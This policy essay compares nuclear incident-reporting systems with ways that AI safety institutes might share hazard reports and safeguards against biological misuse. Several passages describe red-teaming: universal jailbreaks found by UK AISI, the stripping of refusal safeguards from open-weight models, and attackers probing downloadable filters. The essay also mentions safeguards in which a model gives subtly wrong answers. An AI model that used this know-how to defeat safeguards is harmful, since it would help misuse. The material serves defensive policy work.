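The nuclear industry built its warning systems after accidents in which people had important safety information and did not pass it on. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but no effective warning had reached them by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

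In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for nearly three days. Other countries learned that something was wrong when radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away.

Four official systems and one industry association handle most reporting of nuclear accidents and near misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, helps run all four official systems.

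| System | What triggers a report | What the report contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention (1986) | An accident whose release may cross a border and affect safety there | What happened, when and where, followed by details of the release | Other governments, with no limit on use unless the sender asks for confidence |
| International Reporting System for Operating Experience, or IRS (1980) | A reactor event that matters for safety, including a near miss | Description, causes, lessons and repairs | Nuclear professionals in participating countries |
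| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES (1990) | An event the public may want explained | A rating from 0 to 7 and a short account | Everyone |
| Incident and Trafficking Database (1995) | Theft, loss, smuggling or discovery of radioactive material | A notification form from the state | Participating states and some international organisations |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators, or WANO (1989) | A scheduled visit by other operators, or an event at a plant | Weaknesses found in the visit, or lessons from the event | The operator visited, or all members in the case of events |

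### Accidents that may cross a border

The Early Notification Convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may matter for safety in another country. *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires the state to tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". The state must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. It can send an assumed cause and correct it later, so it has no reason to wait for an investigation.

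Each party must also name a contact point available at all hours. The treaty needed only three states' consent to take effect, and 134 had joined by the end of 2024.

The Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. The state that had the accident judges whether the release could matter to its neighbours. States can opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. They do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily.

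In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government admitted releasing it. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to threaten health, so the state responsible could argue that it had no duty to report.

The IAEA often learns of problems in other ways. In 2024 it learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, according to its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). It heard about some from national authorities and others from earthquake alerts or the media. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists 35 events that states communicated through its emergency website in the year to June 2025. The larger figure can include an earthquake alert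 near an undamaged reactor, so the gap between the two does not measure concealment.

More worryingly, only 42% of contact points confirmed the IAEA's test messages in 2024, down from 51% the year before. Some officials may have read the messages without confirming them, but in a real emergency the sender could not tell whether a message had been read.

### Reactor events and near misses

Most reactor events release nothing across a border, so the Convention does not cover them, but the IRS collects reports of them. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which serves mostly richer countries, started the IRS as a trial in 1980 and now runs it jointly with the IAEA. Thirty-seven countries participated in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*.

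The original rules, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, cover a much wider range of events than the Convention. Under these rules, countries should report failures of safety systems, design flaws, near misses, and floods or earthquakes beyond what a plant was built to withstand. They should also report a series of small incidents that would not matter individually.

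A country can send a short description within a month and a detailed report within about three months. The detailed report has 12 fields, including how the plant detected the problem, its possible causes, the lessons and the action taken. The agency forwards reports to other participants within three working days, and may ask a country about an incident it learned about from another source. The two agencies revised the guidelines in 2022, so some of these details may have changed.

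Reports are "Restricted" by default. The authority that receives one decides who else in its country may see it for official purposes. If the reporting country marks a report "Confidential", it goes only to a named list of recipients, who need that country's permission to pass it on. A country without reactors may receive the reports as an observer, provided it promises to contribute if it builds a reactor.

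The public gets digests that each cover three years. Countries filed 258 reports in 2012–2014 (86 a year), according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), and 246 in 2015–2017 (82 a year), according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*. In 2024 they filed 65, about one for every six of the world's 415 operating reactors.

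Fewer reports could mean safer reactors or less willingness to report, and one low year could be chance. If events occur independently at a steady rate, a year with 65 reports is unusual but not extraordinary when the earlier average was 82. Nobody publishes an independent count of reportable events, which would be needed to measure under-reporting.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) credits the feedback with many improvements to equipment, procedures and training. This is plausible, but the agency is judging its own system and doesn't say how many improvements there were. The lessons also change little. The digest for 2015–2017 grouped them under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight, and the IAEA used much the same headings for the lessons it drew from the 2024 reports, though headings that broad would probably recur in any industry.

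National coordinators also meet to discuss recent events. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) describes one week of these meetings, with 35 participants from 23 countries and more than 20 presentations. Engineers can use a meeting to ask about details missing from a written report, which matters when the report's author had to be discreet.

### A number for the public

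The IAEA and the NEA introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990 so that governments could explain events to people who know nothing about reactors. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step up is roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island was a level 5 accident, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were level 7.

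A rating is based on harm to people and the environment, damage or contamination inside the facility, and the failure of protective layers. The third criterion covers near misses. The rater considers how bad the consequences could have been and how many protective layers still worked. An event rated on this criterion alone cannot go above level 3, even if it nearly became a disaster.

The country where an accident happens chooses its rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, and the IAEA does not verify it. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4 in March 2011, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the tsunami. The head of France's nuclear regulator had said publicly within days that the accident was closer to a 6. The scale was never meant for deciding whom to evacuate, and a rating that changes this much is of little use for that purpose.

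Governments now publish few event ratings. They shared 22 on the IAEA's public website in the year to June 2025. According to the site, Mexico reported in November 2026 that medical isotopes had been stolen during transport in the country three days earlier, and rated the theft level 1.

### Stolen and lost material

The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page describes what states are asked to report to the database, from theft and smuggling to accidental loss and the sale of harmless material as radioactive. The IAEA sorts incidents by whether trafficking or malicious use was likely, unlikely or undetermined. States control what they release, because a government that has lost radioactive material may not want to tell thieves what they have or where the police are looking. Outsiders get totals and trends but few details about individual incidents.

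States reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and the intent in another 24% was undetermined. The IAEA's database cannot show how large the black market is, because successful secret sales go unreported.

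Most participants report nothing in a given year.

| Year | Incidents | States reporting, out of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 168 | 31 |
| 2024 | 147 | 32 |
| 2025 | 236 | 34 |

The figures come from Nuclear News' *IAEA issues incident-tracking database fact sheet* (2024), IAEA (2025), UN News' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps* (2025) and the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Many of the states that reported no incidents probably had none to report, since a small country may have few radioactive sources. Others may not have searched thoroughly. The IAEA attributes the jump in 2025 to states reporting old incidents late, so a year's first total is a poor measure of how many incidents took place that year.

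### Companies that review one another

Reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl showed them that an accident in one country could turn voters against nuclear power everywhere. Its members run almost all the world's commercial reactors. About every four years, a team of experienced staff from other companies spends two or three weeks at a plant, watches people work and tells management what is wrong. The findings stay private. WANO also circulates lessons from events to all its members.

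Operators accept this partly because an accident at one plant can shut down others. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan was idle. The political scientist Joseph Rees chose the title *Hostages of Each Other* for his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), WANO's American counterpart.

Operators also get expert advice, and confidentiality lets staff speak frankly without giving material to journalists or opponents in court. Taking part does them little commercial harm, because a plant in Finland does not compete for customers with one in Korea.

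Peer pressure seems to work best when a regulator backs it. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the US regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's criticism then helped force out the company's leaders.

Outsiders find it very difficult to judge WANO's results because the findings are secret. In 2003 its own chairman, Hajimu Maeda, warned members that overconfidence and a loss of interest in learning from others could lead to a major accident. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran their plants and paid much less attention to whether the plants' designs could survive a large flood. WANO widened the reviews after the accident.

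### Events that companies hid and lessons they did not apply

No reporting system can circulate an event that a company conceals from its own government. In June 1999, control rods slipped out of position at the Shika plant in Japan while the reactor was shut down, and an uncontrolled chain reaction, or accidental criticality, ran for 15 minutes. The IRS rules list accidental criticality among the events to report, but the plant's operator hid it until 2007. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) then disclosed that a similar event had probably occurred at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978 and lasted more than seven hours. If TEPCO had reported it at the time, Shika's operators would have known about the danger two decades before their own accident.

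Fukushima is the main example of the opposite failure, in which warnings circulated but did not lead to enough action. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps, and France then strengthened its flood defences. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant near Chennai. By 2006, Japanese regulators and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all electricity there. The ground around the reactors stood at about 10 metres, and in 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but it commissioned more research instead of building defences. The tsunami of March 2011 was about 14 to 15 metres high and knocked out most of the backup power.

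The first official who receives restricted information can also fail to pass it on. After the attacks of September 2001, the US regulator made operators prepare for the loss of large parts of a plant, including its power supply. The measures were sensitive because they concerned terrorism. Japan's regulator learned of them but did not tell TEPCO. In 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident concluded that the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed the measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

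An AI institute that sends a notice marked for named readers only could cause the same failure. The sender should therefore ask the recipient to state who will act on the notice, and by when. An international database records that a warning was sent, which is much easier to count than how many plants moved their generators to higher ground. WANO's visits offer another remedy, because the visitors can check whether a plant has applied an old lesson.

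### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reactors are few, large and licensed, and inspectors can visit them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training the most advanced AI models is also physical, costly and concentrated. He expects that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the case would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made concentrated computing less important.

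His argument works for finding out who trains large models. It is weaker for reporting hazards, because a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied in minutes. Once a company has released the weights, no list of licensed sites covers the people who run them. A system built around the largest companies would also miss many biological AI models.

Identical copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so one good report covers them all. Reactors differ in design, so an engineer who reads about a failed pump in a French reactor has to work out whether the pump in a Korean one has the same weakness. The advantage for AI models shrinks as users modify their copies.

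Measurement is a larger problem. Two competent laboratories testing the same air filter will largely agree on how much radioactive ruthenium it holds, but institutes' scores for the same AI model can differ widely, and the institutes have not agreed on the score at which a biological capability becomes dangerous. A duty to report "significant" capabilities would therefore leave developers even more room for interpretation than the Convention leaves states.

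Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident without Soviet help. Similarly, an institute can test a chatbot sold in its country, or a model that anyone can download, without the developer's help. But no institute abroad can detect what a company has found in a model that it uses only internally.

Reporting between countries also depends on reporting within them. A reactor operator must tell its national regulator about safety problems, and the regulator can close the plant. Regulators then share through the IRS information they already have the power to demand. Apart from the EU's AI Office, the institutes have no such power, so an international reporting system for AI would begin with whatever developers chose to disclose.

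The shared interest that holds WANO together is also weaker among AI developers, who compete for the same customers and may benefit from a rival's scandal. But they would all suffer if a model helped someone cause mass casualties and governments restricted the whole industry, which gives the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement some basis. WANO's method would suit the institutes better than the companies, because the institutes do not sell competing products. For example, staff from the Japanese and Canadian institutes could spend two weeks at UK AISI, watch an evaluation and report privately on its weaknesses, subject to secrecy rules.

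### What institutes could copy

Separate channels for the public and for specialists are the easiest feature to adopt. The nuclear systems let a government publish a severity rating within days, send colleagues a restricted technical report within months and use a different channel in an emergency. Institutes could similarly send the eight-field hazard report as the urgent message and a longer analysis later. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that assume the sender has already found the root cause. The IRS avoids this problem by using a short first report and a longer second one. Institutes should also test their contact lists and publish how many members answered, as the IAEA does.

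The institutes could also protect people who report. Reports to the IRS cover causes and lessons, and the IRS cannot punish the country that sends them. But Shika's managers had more reason to fear their own regulator and the public than any international body, so a promise among institutes would not be enough. Domestic law would have to protect engineers who report problems and treat concealment much more severely than the original mistake.

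A common severity scale would be harder to build but still useful. It could borrow the INES rule of rating near misses by the possible harm and the remaining protection. The following sketch assumes a capability that everyone agrees is serious, and again uses the example of the school homework assistant.

| Level | Meaning for a dangerous capability | School example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All safeguards still work | The assistant knows the answers, but two separate filters block them |
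| 2 | One safeguard has failed and another works | The first filter fails and the second catches the leak |
| 3 | No safeguard works, and nobody is known to have misused the model | Both filters fail, but no pupil has noticed |
| 4–7 | Misuse has caused harm, graded by scale | Pupils use the answers, in one school or across the country |

A minister could understand such a rating without reading any biology. Institutes would first have to agree on which capabilities are serious enough to rate. An open-weight model with one of these capabilities would often start at level 3 and stay there. Institutes could practise rating invented cases, much as national officials train to rate nuclear events, and measure how often they choose the same level.

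INES ratings are public, and a government can usually announce that a reactor has a broken valve without helping anyone to misuse it. A public level 3 rating for a named chatbot would show people who want to misuse it where to look. The trafficking database is therefore a better precedent for AI hazard reports. Institutes could send ratings to one another at once, publish yearly totals, and publicly name a model only after its developer has fixed the hazard.

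## Sharing safeguards that work

A government that receives a hazard report also needs to know how to respond. Another institute or company may already have a safeguard that works, but describing it in detail could help someone defeat it. Developers and suppliers can stop misuse at six main points, and the risk of sharing safeguards differs at each.

| Safeguard | What institutes could share | What an opponent could learn if they published everything |
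|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous data out of training | The filtering method, its cost and its effect on useful skills | Which knowledge is missing, and so what to put back |
| Refusal training | The method, with harmless examples | Where the model draws the line between harmless and harmful requests |
| Filters on questions and answers | The general design, error rates and test results | Which requests the filter would let through |
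| Account monitoring | The kinds of behaviour that prompt a review | How much suspicious activity goes unnoticed |
| Vetted access | The criteria, forms and checks | What a false applicant would have to fake |
| Screening of DNA orders | The software and the standards for checking customers | Which dangerous sequences the software misses |

### How well the safeguards work

For open-weight models, the most encouraging evidence comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them at UK AISI, removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. But they could use dangerous information in the prompt, so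 filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

Filtering may be less durable in biological AI models. War on the Rocks calls the shortage of viral data in models such as Evo 2 the main bottleneck to designing pathogens with them, but Black and colleagues (2025) found that further training on viral data restored some of the missing ability.

Refusal training is easy to copy and, in an open-weight model, easy to remove. Steph Guerra leads work on AI and biology at RAND, an American research organisation. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models whose capabilities were comparable to those of the leading closed models.

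Refusals alone are also weak protection in a closed model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. Claude's own training stopped only 14% of them. Adding separate models that check questions and answers raised this to more than 95%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. These early 2025 figures come from a developer's test of its own product.

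UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an outside measurement of the effort needed to break safeguards. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse (an attack that works on almost any harmful request) in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

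Nobody has published a comparable measurement for account monitoring or vetted access. Both depend on telling malicious users from scientists with similar interests. A Frontier Model Forum brief on biological safeguards warns that monitoring may flag harmless research and that applicants for vetted access can use stolen identities.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains that DNA suppliers can check both the order and the customer. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary source, screening software caught about 97% of the AI-redesigned sequences after the repairs that followed Microsoft's study. The roughly 3% it missed are a good reason to check the customer too. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will fall behind as new sequences become easier to design.

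Another problem is that some companies do not screen orders. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no screening rule that binds all private suppliers. A country could therefore require the best screening software at home and still be exposed to orders that foreign suppliers do not check.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let the testers see

Two accounts from September 2025 describe how institutes and developers improved such safeguards together. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI began testing the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers:

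- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- configurations with particular protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts

The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained its filters further. Some weaknesses lay in how the parts of the product fitted together, which allowed harmful content to pass without triggering any filter. Testers who examined each filter separately could easily have missed them.

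By the end of testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many alarms. An ordinary user who did the same would probably have lost their account. This is the best public evidence that monitoring helps, but it rests on the testers' judgement as reported by OpenAI. OpenAI does not give the number of alarms or say how many of the reported weaknesses it fully fixed.

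CAISI had tested the chemical and biological capabilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year, but the safeguard work OpenAI describes concerned computer security. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

US CAISI and UK AISI both tested several versions of Anthropic's biological safeguard classifiers before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers received models with protections ranging from none to full. They also had design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the classifier's score for each attempt. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

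Anthropic describes five kinds of finding but doesn't give the total number of findings. It patched some of the weaknesses and redesigned the safeguard's architecture in response to one attack, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. When Anthropic published its account, it was still addressing a universal jailbreak that the testers had recently found.

UK AISI confirmed the deep access in a short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which also gives no figures. Readers therefore cannot tell which company's safeguards are stronger. A count of weaknesses would not show this, since a company that gives testers more access should expect them to find more.

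### How a lesson reaches a smaller developer

Other countries receive the repaired models but few of the lessons. A small developer in Kenya, or a government worried about a locally popular model, can learn from the two companies' accounts that testing the whole product matters and that some weaknesses need a redesign.

The existing channels leave large gaps:

- The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange collections of jailbreaks, but only six large companies take part.
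- The Network's best practice document does not cover safeguard tests, and its members have announced no other way to pass on such lessons.
- NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has launched a working group with Concordia AI that brings in experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US. It deals with evaluations of biological capability, so safeguards are at most a side issue.
- In February 2025, RAND and NTI held a workshop in Paris on AI safety institutes and biology. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2025) says that the participants came from advanced industrial economies, so poorer countries had little part in it.

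Companies also give away some finished safeguards. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight models that check the prompts other models receive and the answers they give. A small developer can run either on its own servers instead of paying to build a filter. But an attacker can download the same filter and practise evading it in private, where no company can notice the attempts and close the attacker's account.

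An institute could instead keep its attacks private and run them on a developer's model. Suppose a Korean developer gives UK AISI access to its chatbot. The institute runs 200 attacks of five kinds, rewritten to request something harmless that the chatbot is instructed to refuse, such as next week's exam answers. It then tells the developer that 12 of the 40 attacks of one kind succeeded, and which sort of repair worked elsewhere. The developer learns which kind of attack to defend against without receiving a collection of working attacks.

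UK AISI would need permission to use anything specific to OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, and many attacks would not work against a different filter. A good result would also be only weak evidence that a filter could stop new attacks. Still, this would take fewer resources than the months of testing that the large companies received, and it would let the institute help foreign developers without revealing other developers' weaknesses.

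### Managed access to biological AI models

Conversation filters do not suit most biological AI models, so vetted access matters more for them. The most developed plan for it is NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 further experts and a workshop.

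| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
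| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

From level 2 upwards, API access at each level follows the rule for the full model at the level below. This is because the host keeps the weights and can watch for unusual use and stop it, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the full model.

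The checks build on one another. For "identifiable, legitimate users", the host confirms an email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution. To establish a reason for access, it also verifies the person's identity more thoroughly, perhaps with a video call, and looks for publications or other signs of scientific work. To confirm a specific project, it also checks the funding or speaks to a colleague. DNA suppliers often ask for more before they fill a risky order.

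The framework offers other countries a practical benefit, because many scientists lack the computers or programming skills to use an open model, and a hosted version requires neither. Carter and Butchello argue that controlled access can therefore reach more people than open release. They also want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly.

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established universities. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexible criteria for the Global South, and one wanted a person, not just software, to judge applications. Some also thought that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. An institute could vouch for its own country's researchers, so that a host in California would not have to guess whether a laboratory in Nairobi was genuine. *Know Your Scientist*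 (2026) proposes a similar role for research institutions, in a three-tier scheme that also monitors what users do.

The framework is voluntary, and there is no evidence yet that it prevents misuse. Like the Biosecurity Data Levels, it can't cover data that is already public. Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI | bio, therefore wants to control the much larger datasets that scientists will produce in the next few years. NTI plans to define the risk levels more precisely and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the approach.

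### RAND's layers and the AI Biosecurity Lab

In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy that assumes each of these safeguards can fail. It combines nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and the people who buy them. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs among companies and governments. The other three aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and better ways to identify attackers.

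The strategy focuses on attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, as Guerra explained on a RAND podcast. A lone amateur might give up if a chatbot refuses to help or a supplier rejects the order. Those obstacles will not stop a state with a weapons programme, but the state might hold back if it expected others to contain the outbreak quickly and trace it.

RAND says that several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and a calculation with invented percentages shows why. Suppose four layers of protection each stop 60% of attempts, independently of one another. Then 2.6% of attempts get through. If the attacker can buy DNA in a country that doesn't screen orders, only three layers remain and 6.4% get through. If the attacker also uses an open-weight model without its safeguards, 16% get through. Whatever the real percentages are, every country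 that sells DNA affects the result for all the others.

The strategy is therefore useful to countries that have no AI company and no early access to models. They can watch for unusual outbreaks, prepare to respond and require DNA suppliers to screen orders, all without knowing how anyone's filter works.

RAND's proposal to combine warning signs is harder to carry out. As Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises it, someone who tries several AI models and several suppliers may look harmless to each company but suspicious to anyone who sees the whole pattern. However, a virologist could easily set off both an AI company's alarm and a DNA supplier's alarm by doing ordinary work. If each alarm went off for 1% of innocent customers, both would go off for only one in 10,000 if the alarms were independent, but this kind of overlap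 would make the rate higher. The organisation that combined the signals would also hold private data about scientists in many countries, so the question of who would run RAND's shared system needs an answer.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) raises the concern that RAND's strategy would hinder research by restricting some of the tools and data that help scientists find new drugs. Guerra replied that tiered access could still give legitimate scientists the sensitive data. She also told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, which gives governments some time to build the slower parts of the strategy.

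The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, will work mainly on detection and response. According to a government text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it will be an independent non-profit that will help detect new threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million, OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports a further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

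The Lab could have a lot to offer other countries, because sharing a vaccine or a method of detecting outbreaks does not reveal how to get past a chatbot's filter. The government says it will work with international partners and strengthen global resilience, but it has not announced the terms on which other countries would receive the Lab's results. Much of the Lab's support comes as credits for two companies' products, so foreign partners might need the same products to use what it develops. The Lab does not replace UK AISI's work on safeguards. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes both bodies as part of a British attempt to act as an "honest broker" in AI. A published commitment to share would make that attempt more convincing.

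### The lock that America described to its rival

Governments have shared safeguards with an enemy before. Around 1960, the United States kept nuclear warheads in Europe on or near its allies' aircraft and missiles, sometimes with little more than an American guard to prevent unauthorised use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered that such weapons be fitted with permissive action links, which are internal locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

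In December 1962 John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, described the coded locks on American nuclear warheads in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Soviet Union could learn from the speech that the locks existed, what they were for and that the Americans thought them worth installing. The United States did not disclose the circuit designs, how the locks fitted into the warheads or how the codes were handled. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to establish how much it owed to the American disclosure.

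The Americans had good reason to describe the idea. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted. The lock made a weapon no more powerful or accurate, so the Soviet Union gained little it could use against the United States. Soviet engineers did not have to trust American equipment, because they could build their own version and keep their own codes. One possible drawback was that a government with better control of its weapons may feel safer about keeping them ready to fire.

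The principle was also simple enough to explain in a speech. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that more complex safety technology is harder to share with a rival, because engineers must work closely together and may reveal other secrets. The United States had this problem with Pakistan after 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that it paid for training and equipment to protect Pakistan's weapons but did not hand over the locks. American lawyers saw legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials worried that an American device might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. A Chinese developer could have the same worry about a filter from a US company, and would probably prefer a description it could use to build its own.

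### Why a filter is harder to share than a lock

Since the 1880s, cryptographers have followed the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A well-made lock on a warhead comes close to meeting this standard. A thief who understands how the lock works still needs the code, and has to get hold of a warhead before trying to break the lock.

An AI filter relies on a learned boundary between harmful and harmless requests rather than a secret key, so an attacker who knows where the boundary lies can look for a harmful request that the filter treats as harmless. Anyone with an account can also try, as often as the monitoring allows. The 2025 collaborations are direct evidence that inside knowledge helps. OpenAI says its non-public information let UK AISI find failures that would have been much harder for an outsider to find, and Anthropic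 says its documents saved testers from searching blindly.

Those documents were far more detailed than McNaughton's speech. Developers have published the principle "use a second model to check the answers" without making their filters useless. The scores, the exact rules and the record of past failures are more like the circuit design. Institutes could give the principle, its cost and its measured effect to everyone, including China, and share the rest only with people repairing a particular system. The tiers for sharing weaknesses already work roughly this way.

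Some experimental safeguards would fail even with that much openness. The Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions training a model to give subtly wrong instructions for dangerous work, and secretly slowing down a suspicious user. These safeguards work best on someone who doesn't suspect them. They could also mislead an honest scientist, who would have no way to know that the answer was deliberately wrong. An institute should be reluctant to recommend such safeguards to others.

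However, secrecy also has a drawback, because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and each model has an independent 90% chance of resisting a serious attacker for a year. The chance that all ten resist is only 35%. If shared lessons raise each model's chance to 98%, the combined chance rises to 82%. Helping the developers with the weakest safeguards could therefore do more good than further improving the best filter.

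Using different tests protects institutes from a shared blind spot, but companies don't get similar protection from using different filters, because an attacker needs only one to fail. If all ten developers shared a filter with a 98% chance of holding, the chance of all ten models staying protected would also be 98%. But attackers would concentrate on that filter, so its chance of holding would probably drop, and one successful attack would open all ten models. Developers could reduce this danger by each adding a second filter behind the shared one and keeping its details private.

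## Who takes part and what contributors receive

How much an institute can share depends on who is asking. Close allies already exchange secrets. Countries without a leading AI developer can contribute tests and experts, but they may stop if others get all the benefits. Rivals can share the least, although a dangerous open-weight model released in one country would soon be available in the other.

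### How America and Britain exchange nuclear secrets

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 the US Congress banned the sharing of nuclear weapons secrets with any other country. Britain continued alone and tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed exchanges with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July that year.

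The agreement lets the two sides exchange secrets for defence planning, training, judging what an enemy could do, designing delivery systems and developing military reactors. A separate clause lets one side share weapon design information when it decides that the other needs it to improve its own weapons. The recipient must protect what it receives and cannot give it to a third country without consent.

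Scientists carry out much of the exchange in joint working groups. There have been more than a dozen, each covering one subject, such as warhead physics, high explosives or accident response. A participant therefore needs to see only the secrets relevant to one subject.

Britain received much of the United States' nuclear weapons information because of its own work. At the first meetings, in the late summer of 1958, the Americans heard what the British had worked out for themselves before disclosing the most advanced American designs. The arrangement is still in place, and in 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from the part that covers transfers of materials and equipment.

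However, the agreement permits disclosure without requiring either government to share any particular secret, and either can start sharing less without breaking the treaty.

### A small core within the Network

The United States, the UK, Canada and Australia could form a similar core among the Network's ten members. They already share intelligence with one another and with New Zealand, which is outside the Network. They also cooperate on defence against chemical and biological weapons, so some of their officials have the necessary clearances and know their counterparts.

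An agreement among the four countries could name two or three purposes, such as judging how much a model would help someone make a weapon and checking whether its safeguards hold. Working groups could then cover test questions, elicitation, chemistry and biological AI models. Without a shared agreement, each pair of countries would have to negotiate separately, which would take six agreements for the four countries and 45 for all ten members.

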